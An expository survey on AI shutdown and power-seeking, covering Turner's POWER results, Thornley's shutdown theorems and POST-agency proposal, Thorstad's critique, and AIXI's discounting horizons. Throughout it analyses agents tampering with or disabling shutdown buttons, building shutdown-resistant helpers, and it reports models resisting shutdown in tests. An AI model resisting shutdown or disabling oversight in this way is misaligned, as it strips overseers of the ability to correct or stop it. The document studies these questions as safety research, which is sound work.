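Which action is more power-seeking can also depend on the agent's patience. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. Going down leads directly to a choice between two final states, while going up leads to a choice among three after an extra step in which the agent has no choice.

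With uniform random rewards, going down gives a POWER of 2/3 at any γ. Going up gives (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because the forced step is worth 1/2 on average and the later choice is worth 3/4. Going down therefore gives more power when γ is below 2/3, and going up gives more when it is above. As γ approaches 1, staying put gives the most power, about 6/7, because the agent can still reach any of the five final states or remain where it is. But an agent that always stayed put would never reach a final state, and for most goals one of the five is better than staying.

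At γ = 0, only the choices available at the next step count towards power. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post on the same results, adds that when actions have deterministic outcomes and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent with γ = 0 has no general tendency to prefer one action over another. This matches the 12–12 split in the table.

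Turner's formula for delays also implies a limit on how much distant options can matter. If ℓ forced steps come first, even an unlimited number of options afterwards gives a POWER of at most (1+γ^ℓ)/2. This exceeds the POWER of an immediate choice between two final states only if γ^ℓ is above 1/3, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.6 half-lives, or 109 steps at γ = 0.99. The limit is this tight because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out prizes as large as the paperclip maximizer's.

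Since POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't prove a matching result about which actions are optimal. They leave that to future work and only conjecture that at γ near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What a cutoff does

All of these theorems assume a process that never ends. With a hard cutoff, a natural counterpart of POWER is the best achievable reward per step over the remaining steps, again averaged over goals. In Turner's example without discounting, going up is worth 3/4 − 1/(4n) if n steps remain after the move, which is more than 2/3 only if n is above 3. If the forced stretch lasts ℓ steps, n has to be above 3ℓ. If it lasts until the cutoff, going up gives a POWER of 1/2, the same as being off, no matter how many options would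 have followed the forced stretch.

In the shutdown example, with rewards 0 to 3 and no discounting, 12 of the 24 goals favour staying on if only one step counts after the choice. If four or more steps count, 16 do, as many as for an agent with no cutoff and γ near 1. A cutoff therefore removes the tendency to avoid shutdown only if the agent's meaningful choices come too late to count. It doesn't create a tendency to accept shutdown, because the goals are evenly split when one step is left. With a fixed deadline, the tendency to avoid shutdown fades as the date approaches, but an agent with a sliding window keeps it.

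The general idea doesn't require an endless future either. Tarsney uses decision trees that end after finitely many choices, and defines power as access to a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that no longer exists has only one distribution available, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing, so survival never reduces power and usually increases it. But this applies to a real agent with a cutoff only if its survival affects the outcomes it values up to that cutoff.

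### Goals that fit the training

Training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not drawn at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the "training-compatible goal set", the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

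In this setting, the trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. During training, the agent never visited the states it can reach from there, so goals that fit the training can assign any rewards to those states. The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. It requires γ to be large enough that the expected discounted number of visits to this state is greater than 1.

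Suppose shutdown has reward a, the other state has reward b, and the discounted number of visits to the other state is V. The agent receives a only once, so if shutdown is best, a is at least bV and therefore larger than b. If the two rewards are swapped, the other state is worth aV and shutdown only b, so the agent avoids shutdown.

If the agent can remain in the state once it gets there, the condition becomes γ^(d−1)/(1−γ) > 1, where d is the number of steps needed to reach it:

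| Steps to reach the state | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.966 |

If n states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for ninety-nine. A higher γ lets states further away meet the condition, but a cutoff excludes them. Without discounting, a state counts only if the agent can reach it with at least one step left to spend there, so n shrinks as a deadline approaches and is zero when one step remains.

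The thresholds are this low because the shutdown reward counts only once, while the agent can collect the other reward repeatedly. If shutdown gave its reward forever, as Off did in the earlier example, the swap would fail for every state more than one step away at any γ below 1. The result also requires that no reward is negative, which excludes agents that could avoid negative rewards by shutting down. And it assumes that training picks each goal in the compatible set with equal probability. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions, and the last seems the hardest to defend. Training tends to produce some generalizations much more readily than others, and if it favoured goals that permit shutdown, the 90% figure would not be a reliable prediction of the agent's behaviour.

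The pairing argument itself doesn't need perfectly rational agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which supplies the theorem that Krakovna and Kramar use, extends it to any decision procedure whose choice one can redirect by changing a parameter, such as its goal. This excludes a procedure that always picks the same action. Turner later became sceptical of the original work. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorems, he called the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

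### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that the theorems address the wrong claim. Even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

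Avoiding a terminal state is very different from disempowering people. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Power in the formal sense is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want it in order to save whales. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

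Thorstad also asks whether a simple design change would remove the danger. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland. In the small example, if Off became a Dreamland of ten states, a very patient agent's best final state would be there for 10 out of 12 equally likely goals. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between being in any of these ten states and being off. Thorstad has sympathy for this objection, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also undermines the original argument.

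Thorstad's remaining objection is to the swaps. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. If its reward is 3 for shutdown and at most 2 for everything else, it shuts down, however many rearrangements would have led it to stay on. The number of rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other goals, but Thorstad doubts this for a system that is good at learning values. He argues that someone who would help an old lady across the street did not come close to wanting to rob her.

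The best available reply combines two arguments, but neither fully answers the objection about swaps. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers it, because it counts only goals that are indistinguishable in training and rearranges rewards only where training gave no information. But Thorstad can answer that a capable system generalizes from what it has learned, so even these goals aren't equally likely. Counting goals can't establish which ones training favours, because that is an empirical question.

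Tarsney, who responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, links gaining power to taking it from others. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. Power is then at least partly rivalrous, and seeking it means reducing someone else's. Power need not be rivalrous when agents agree or defer. In his example, friends who would all accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings each have complete power over the order. Tarsney doesn't work out formally when power is rivalrous, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random.

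He also proves that without some knowledge of an agent's goals, it isn't always possible to tell which of two positions the agent would prefer. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome and get one of the other nine at random, while the other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds only one outcome bad would prefer the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that finds only one outcome good would prefer the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%.

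*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument needs substantial further assumptions to show that shutting down AI systems would be catastrophically difficult. One of these is that the agent is patient, since an agent with a discount factor below the takeover threshold γ* could prefer to stay on and still have no reason to resist shutdown.

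## A patient fact-finder and its shutdown button

If impatient agents have less reason to resist shutdown, designers could try to build impatient agents. But Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that an agent must be patient to be useful, and that the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to control whether people shut it down.

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing powerful agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Some AI systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, don't pose this problem because they don't know that people can shut them down and couldn't stop them anyway. But if an agent knows about the button and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down depends partly on what it wants. The definition includes competence because developers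 might pass over a safe but useless design for a useful but unsafe one.

Thornley proves three theorems about such agents. The First Theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button and has no objection to tampering as such. The agent then always tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it would rather keep running, or to get the button pressed if it would rather shut down.

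An agent indifferent about shutdown would have no reason to touch the button, but the Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because adding one fact to either life in such a pair makes the agent prefer that life.

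### The Third Theorem

In practice, tampering takes time and resources that the agent could spend on its goal. The Third Theorem addresses whether this cost is enough to deter it. It represents a trajectory, or possible life of the agent, by the utility at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means utility 6 at step 1, utility 2 at step 2 and shutdown at step 3. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

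- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Option set independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto indifference: it is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

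The agent must also be minimally patient. In at least one trajectory, it accepts a loss of e utility at an early step for a gain of ke at a later one, and it turns down an early gain of e that would reduce its later utility by le. The numbers k and l are exchange rates between early and late utility, and they can be lower for a more patient agent.

The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the button just before the later utility arrives.

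1. By completeness, the agent prefers to continue, prefers shutdown or is indifferent.
2. If it prefers to continue, it likes ⟨i, j⟩ better than ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Because it is patient, it likes ⟨i−e, j+ke⟩ better still. By transitivity, it will give up e early on for a future without the shutdown.
3. If it prefers shutdown, it likes ⟨i, shutdown⟩ better than ⟨i, j⟩, which it likes better than ⟨i+e, j−le⟩. By transitivity, it will forgo an early gain of e to get the shutdown.
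4. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

More patient agents accept a lower exchange rate k, so they will make a larger sacrifice e for a given later gain ke. They will therefore sacrifice more to prevent the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed if they prefer shutdown.

An agent that maximizes discounted utility meets all these conditions, provided that γ is above zero and the later step comes before any cutoff. It ranks every option by a single number, which depends only on the utilities and their probabilities. For consecutive steps, k and l must be above 1/γ. The theorem also covers agents that discount in other ways or don't add up utilities. But it concerns only what an agent would be willing to give up in order to tamper, and doesn't show that the agent will have an opportunity to make that trade.

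### Fifty facts now or 101 later

In Thornley's example, the agent's utility at each step is the number of facts it discovers. Thornley argues that to be even modestly useful, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down right after step 1 or runs through step 2 without discovering anything. Then it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, and by transitivity it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩ too. The agent will therefore give up all 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2 and discover 101 facts instead.

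In the discounted model, 101 facts at step 2 are worth 101γ facts at step 1. The agent prefers them to 50 facts now if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. The most it will give up to prevent the shutdown is also 101γ, because an agent that is willing to invest in a later result is equally willing to protect it. Both fall together if the 101 facts are further away. The table shows the largest number of facts the agent will give up at step 1:

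| γ | 101 facts at step 2 | 101 facts at step 11 | 101 facts at step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 35.2 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

These figures assume that shutdown is certain unless the agent prevents it. If tampering only lowers the risk of shutdown from 1% to zero, an agent with γ = 0.99 will give up only about one fact to protect the 101 facts at step 2.

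With a cutoff after step 1, nothing the agent discovers at step 2 counts, so it won't give up even one fact to prevent the shutdown, and it has no motive to work at step 2 if nobody presses the button. With a sliding window of one step, it would work at step 2, since that step would count once it arrived, but at step 1 it would still refuse to trade 50 facts for 101. A later fixed deadline, as in proposals for agents that shut themselves down at a set time, allows more preparation but also gives the agent more to lose from an earlier shutdown.

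### Does useful work require patience?

Thornley expects an agent without even minimal patience to be of little use. Each action starts a new step, so the agent would choose every action for its immediate effect and would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

A programming task might take an hour, with one action per second and utility only at the end. At γ = 0.99, the result has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the start, so the agent would prefer almost any distraction. γ has to be about 0.9998 for the result to count half as much as immediate utility. But an agent that patient would also give up as much as half the value of the task to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finishing.

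More patience may not always make an agent more useful. An agent with γ = 1 and a deadline at the end of the hour can do the programming task as well as one that cares about the next century. The agent with the deadline has a reason to prevent a shutdown during the hour, but no reason to prevent one afterwards. Patience beyond the length of the work gives an agent more reason to resist shutdown without making it better at the work. An agent running a company for five years, however, has to care about results five years away, unless someone else judges at each step which action is best in the long run.

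Thornley calls impatience a promising approach and suggests training agents with a discounted reward. Even a minimally patient agent will sometimes accept a loss to tamper with the button, so the key question is whether people can keep the actual loss from tampering larger than the agent would accept.

Training the agent to dislike tampering could make tampering less attractive, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. Training can cover only some of the ways to interfere with a button, and a capable agent might find others, such as building a decoy or talking people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be too weak. Suppose the fact-finder has γ = 0.99, dislikes tampering as much as losing 60 facts, and would otherwise have found 50 facts in the step it spends tampering. Together these are equivalent to losing 110 facts, which is enough to deter it if it could discover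 101 facts at step 2, but not if it could discover 1,000.

### When people ask the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad asks him to. Thorstad directs this objection at the First Theorem, which describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked it to do anything, but the objection also bears on the fact-finder.

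A shutdown request can change what the agent believes, because it is evidence that continuing could turn out badly. Suppose the fact-finder learns from the request that continuing might destroy 1,000 facts instead of adding 101. If the chance of this is above 101/1,101, or about 9%, continuing has a negative expected value and the agent prefers shutdown at any γ above zero. A more patient agent would then give up more to cause the shutdown. Thorstad doesn't count this as a failure, and his own version of the shutdown problem drops the requirement that agents not cause their own shutdown.

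The agent may also care about the request itself. If it cares about what people want, the request gives it a new reason not to tamper, so it no longer meets the First Theorem's condition that the agent has no objection to tampering. In the Third Theorem, its utility would be lower at any step in which it defied people.

Neither consideration would stop an agent that cares only about facts from resisting a shutdown that people want for reasons unrelated to facts. Thornley takes such agents seriously because nobody knows how to train an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that sometimes failing to do what people want, as his dog does, is very different from caring so little about them that one causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

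This is a good reply to the claim Thorstad set out to examine, that shutting down AI systems in time to prevent an existential catastrophe would be very difficult. Thornley's problem also includes routine shutdowns. An agent might care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning and still resist being switched off halfway through a task. Some models from 2025 and 2026 have resisted shutdown in tests, though the tests did not measure patience. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues found that one such model disregarded 11.7% of requests on one set of tasks.

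### Planning ahead without resisting shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a solution that doesn't require impatience, which is to train agents to have incomplete preferences. These agents satisfy "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

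Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. To train a POST agent, designers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues have found that this works in simple reinforcement learning agents.

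The fact-finder example shows how POST blocks the Third Theorem. A POST agent can still prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, since both have length 2. But it has no preference between either of them and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which has length 1. Adding facts to one side would never create a preference, so this is a gap in the agent's preferences rather than ordinary indifference. Completeness rules out such gaps, so the theorem's proof, which starts from Completeness, doesn't apply to the agent.

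Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. On Thornley's account, an agent can never in practice be certain when shutdown will come. A competent agent gives every possible length some probability whichever action it takes, so it always chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Someone who has no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel, for instance, won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Thornley derives Neutrality from these assumptions. Neutrality says that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

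Suppose the fact-finder can either work at step 1 or spend that step disabling the button. If it is still running at step 2, it discovers 101 facts in either case.

| | Work | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown before step 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Facts if shutdown comes before step 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Facts if it runs for both steps | 151 | 101 |
| Expected number of facts | 60.1 | 90.9 |

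An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts disables the button. If the agent discounts future facts, it still disables the button when the discount factor γ is above about 0.62. A neutral agent works instead, because working yields 50 more facts for either length.

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for short lives and the other for long ones. For these Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An ordinary agent multiplies the utility it expects at each length by the probability of that length, and adds up the results. A neutral+ agent leaves out the probabilities and maximizes

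u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

where uₗ is the utility it expects if its life has length l. Consider the choice between 50 facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2. Taking the 50 facts yields 50 for either length, or 100 in total. Waiting yields nothing for the short life and 101 for the long one, so the neutral+ agent waits. It gives up 50 facts for a better result at step 2, but won't give up a single fact to make it more likely that it reaches step 2.

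An impatient agent with γ below 0.495 would take the 50 facts. Designers can make a neutral+ agent as patient as they like by setting, in training, how much a fact counts for each length. Counting facts equally for lengths 1 and 2, as in this example, has the same effect as an even chance of surviving to step 2, or a γ of 0.5. If the weights of successive lengths shrink by a constant factor γ, the agent weights utility at each step as an ordinary discounter does. An agent that discounts because it might cease to exist usually has a reason to reduce that risk, but a neutral+ agent doesn't, because its weights stay the same whatever it does. Even if it knows that disabling the button would work, it acts as if it couldn't change the chance of shutdown.

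### Exceptions and costs

The argument works only if the agent must give up something to resist shutdown. Thornley thinks it almost always will have to, but discusses exceptions. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that was the best site. This possibility is a reason to have several buttons.

Commitments made in advance are a harder case. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user will get either good or bad news, with equal probability. After bad news, it will run through step 3 but earn nothing there. After good news, it would earn $3 at step 3 but has only a 20% chance of still running. If it builds a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after good news, that chance rises to 80%. Average earnings at step 3, counting only the cases where the agent is still running, rise from $0.50 to $1.33. A neutral agent therefore builds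 the robot if it costs nothing. With equal weights on the two possible lengths, a neutral+ agent would pay up to about 42 cents at step 1, since it counts the cost once for each length. Thornley expects such commitments to cost too much in most cases, and expects agents not to try to hide them.

In an online discussion of the proposal, Thornley also concedes that POST alone may not stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies would be neutral too, and Thornley argues that capable agents that aren't neutral would be harder to make and easier for people to notice.

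Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 at step 1 by working or $2 by stealing, and then $100 at step 2 if it is still running. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown before step 2 from 1% to 99%. Whether the agent runs for one step or two, stealing yields a dollar more, so a neutral agent steals. The user can expect about $3 from this agent and $100 from one that works. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist, so people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as bad.

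Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who thinks he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger's mistake is ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates the comparison and answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the two outcomes. A POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so its choice is consistent with its preferences. But its users may well have a preference, and they bear the loss.

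Thorstad's main example comes from experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and lets it collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. It still gets a perfect "Usefulness" score, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. If the longer life let it collect 100 coins, the POST agent would average 50.5. With two possible lengths, it can lose at most half of the coins, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

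Outside training, if Thornley is right that real choices always involve the same set of possible lengths, this random choice would disappear. The agent would still spend no resources to avoid shutdown, even when its users would want it to. Damage doesn't shorten a trajectory, because its length depends only on when the agent receives the shutdown signal. A neutral robot will therefore wait for a gap in traffic rather than risk being hit by a car, since a wrecked robot would achieve nothing for the rest of a trajectory of the same length.

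Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax. He argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and why they would resist.

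## AIXI: a universal agent that needs a horizon

The calculations so far took the agent's discount factor and cutoff as given, but designers must choose them. The choice is hardest for an agent that should do well in any environment. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, though no computer could run it.

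At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. If the shortest program for an environment is n bits long, that environment starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple environments count for more. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Environments lose weight when they predict the observations badly. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the environments. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so AIXI is only an ideal.

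Solomonoff's weighting determines AIXI's beliefs but not how much it values later rewards. Hutter describes the model as free of adjustable parameters but concedes that its horizon is the only significant arbitrary choice he sees. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the agent both a fixed lifetime and a constant discount factor γ.

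### Hutter's options

The simplest option is a fixed lifetime of m steps. If people know the agent will run for exactly that long, summing the rewards over those steps is correct. But they usually don't know, because how long they keep an agent running depends on how good its results are. An agent with a distant end date might also delay useful results for a long time to gain slightly more total reward.

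A constant γ needs no end date, and it suits an agent with a fixed chance of surviving each step. Hutter objects that it introduces its own time scale of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is just as arbitrary as a lifetime. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe another problem, which concerns learning, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. With a constant γ, it eventually stops experimenting because the benefit of learning more would come too late to matter, and it may then play the worse machine forever.

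Hutter's third option is a horizon that grows with the agent's age. For example, reward at step t could have a weight of 1/t². The weight falls by half between step 10 and about step 14, and again by half between step 1,000 and about step 1,414, so the agent always looks ahead by about the same fraction of its age. Hutter compares this to people, who he thinks seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived. The exponent still needs a justification, and the agent is very short-sighted when young.

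Hutter prefers a more extreme version, in which step t has weight 2 to the power −K(t). Here K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number t. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. But K is uncomputable, and the weights don't fall steadily. If t is a huge round number, a short program can output it, so step t can have far more weight than most of the steps before it.

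The last option is to let the lifetime go to infinity. Hutter shows that one can always define such an agent by picking actions that are best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", he also gives an example of what can go wrong, in which an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days off, and only the days off bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only 72 days off. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent works for the first 100. The first day off comes later as the lifetime grows, so an agent with no end date works forever and gets no reward.

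Maximizing the average reward per step doesn't help either, because a finite stretch of time has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. Such an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its average.

In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon matters much if the horizon is long and easy to describe, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps. The choice would matter a great deal in his own holiday problem, where an agent with that lifetime would work for about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ days before its first day off.

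### When an agent keeps to its plans

Lattimore and Hutter approached the choice differently, by working out which discounting rules are time-consistent. They describe a rule by a discount matrix, a table with one column for each step at which the agent makes a decision. The column lists the weights that the agent gives, at that moment, to the current step and all later ones. Here are the first columns for four rules, each written as a list of weights for steps 0 to 4, with a dash for steps that have passed:

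| Rule | Weights at step 0 | Weights at step 1 | Weights at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, T = 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, –, 1, 1, 0 |
| Sliding window of two steps | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | –, 1, 1, 0, 0 | –, –, 1, 1, 0 |
| Constant γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | –, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | –, –, 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Power weights, 1/(t+1)² | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 | –, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 | –, –, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 |

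They prove that a rule is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each later step, the agent's weights for the remaining steps are its original weights for those steps, all multiplied by the same positive number.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since rescaling all the weights leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

For the other direction, suppose that a later column is not a rescaling of the first. Then the relative weights of two future steps have changed. Say that at step 0 the agent gives step 8 half as much weight as step 5, but at step 3 it gives step 8 80% as much. It must choose between 0.65 units of utility at step 5 and 1 unit at step 8. At step 0 it compares 0.65 with 0.5 and plans to take the earlier reward. At step 3 it compares 0.65 with 0.8 and prefers to wait. It has learned nothing new in between, so the rule is inconsistent. Whenever the ratio changes,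 setting the earlier reward between the old and new ratios creates such a reversal. A step's weight changing between zero and a positive number also counts as a change, because the agent starts or stops caring about rewards at that step.

A fixed deadline passes the test because steps before the deadline keep their weights and steps after it stay at zero. Discounting by a constant factor γ before the deadline doesn't change this, since each passing step only multiplies the remaining weights by 1/γ. A sliding window fails because step 2 has weight zero at first and weight 1 later, and no multiple of zero is 1.

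The theorem also shows why a constant γ is special. Suppose weights depend only on delay, and call them w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. After one step, every later step is one step closer, so the weights of steps 1, 2 and 3 change from w₁, w₂ and w₃ to w₀, w₁ and w₂. If the new weights are the old ones times α, then w₀ = αw₁, w₁ = αw₂, and so on. Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same discount factor, γ = 1/α.

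Strotz's 1955 version of this result applied to continuous time and assumed that people use the same discount function at every moment. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers discrete time and stochastic environments, and it allows the discount weights to change with the agent's age.

This allows consistent rules that Strotz's assumption excludes, such as power weights that depend on the date rather than the delay. These weights stay the same as the agent ages. The agent becomes more patient over time but has no reason to regret this, because it already gave those later steps the same relative weights when it was young. If taking control from people is not worthwhile for such an agent early on but would be later, the young agent already wants its older self to do it.

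Hutter had treated power weights as roughly the same as a hard cutoff that moves further away with age. But under the later theorem, the moving cutoff, unlike power weights, is inconsistent because it keeps giving weight to steps that had none before.

An agent that cares only about the current step also fails the test, because it gives step 5 no weight until step 5 arrives. It is a borderline case, though, because at every earlier step it was indifferent to what it might do at step 5, so it never breaks a plan it cared about.

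### An offer that improves with waiting

Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent that can stop once for a rising payoff shows the difference in more detail. After t steps of waiting, stopping pays (t+1)/(t+2), which approaches 1 without ever reaching it. At γ = 0.9, the choice at the start looks like this:

| Steps waited | Payoff | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
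| 2 | 0.75 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to wait two steps and does so. More generally, an agent with a constant γ and no cutoff keeps waiting at step t as long as (t+2)² is less than 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999 it waits 30 steps, far fewer than its effective horizon of about 1,000, because by then the payoff is close to 1 and can grow little more.

The agent with an undiscounted two-step window waits forever, and a longer window would not change that. With a window of 1,000 steps, at every step it would plan to stop 999 steps later.

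With a fixed deadline and no discounting, the agent waits until the last step that counts. If T = 10, it waits nine steps and gets 10/11, or about 0.91. This is more than the agent with γ = 0.9 gets, and as long as nothing interrupts it, waiting doesn't make the outcome worse by its own standards. If it also discounts with γ = 0.9, it stops after two steps, just as it would without the deadline.

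The fixed deadline ensures that a best policy exists here. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses almost the same problem to show that an agent without discounting or a deadline may have no best policy. The agent should stop eventually, but whenever it plans to stop, stopping one step later would be better.

Discounting inside a sliding window can also prevent endless waiting. At γ = 0.9, an agent with a two-step window waits at step 0, where waiting is worth 0.6 and stopping 0.5, and again at step 1, where waiting is worth 0.675 and stopping 0.667. At step 2, waiting is worth 0.72 and stopping 0.75, so the agent stops. It gets the same payoff as an agent with no cutoff.

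Lattimore and Hutter prove in general that if the weights change only slightly from one step to the next, an agent that changes plans loses only a little utility, as judged by its original weights. For a window of N steps with a constant γ inside it, and utility between 0 and 1 at each step, their bound on the loss works out to γᴺ⁻¹(1−γᴺ⁻¹)/(1−γ) steps of utility. At γ = 0.99, the agent could lose up to about 23 steps of utility out of a possible 63 with a 100-step window, and at most 0.7 out of a possible 99 with a 500-step window. Without discounting, the bound is N−1 steps out of a possible N, so it rules out almost no loss.

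The limit on utility per step is essential. In the earlier workshop example, capacity could double without end, and an agent with γ = 0.9 and a three-step window kept building forever. A designer who uses a sliding window therefore needs weights that are close to zero at the edge of the window and stakes that grow no faster than the weights shrink.

### Experiments and later work

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discounting rules in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator for AIXI-like agents. The agent already knew its environment, so its choices reflected discounting and planning, not learning. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that paid 1,000 after six moves and nothing before. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path earned 33,000, and one that nearly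 always took the small reward earned 792.

With a constant γ, the agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. It took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the path when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it sometimes switched between the two, probably because its planning method only estimates each option's value by sampling possible futures.

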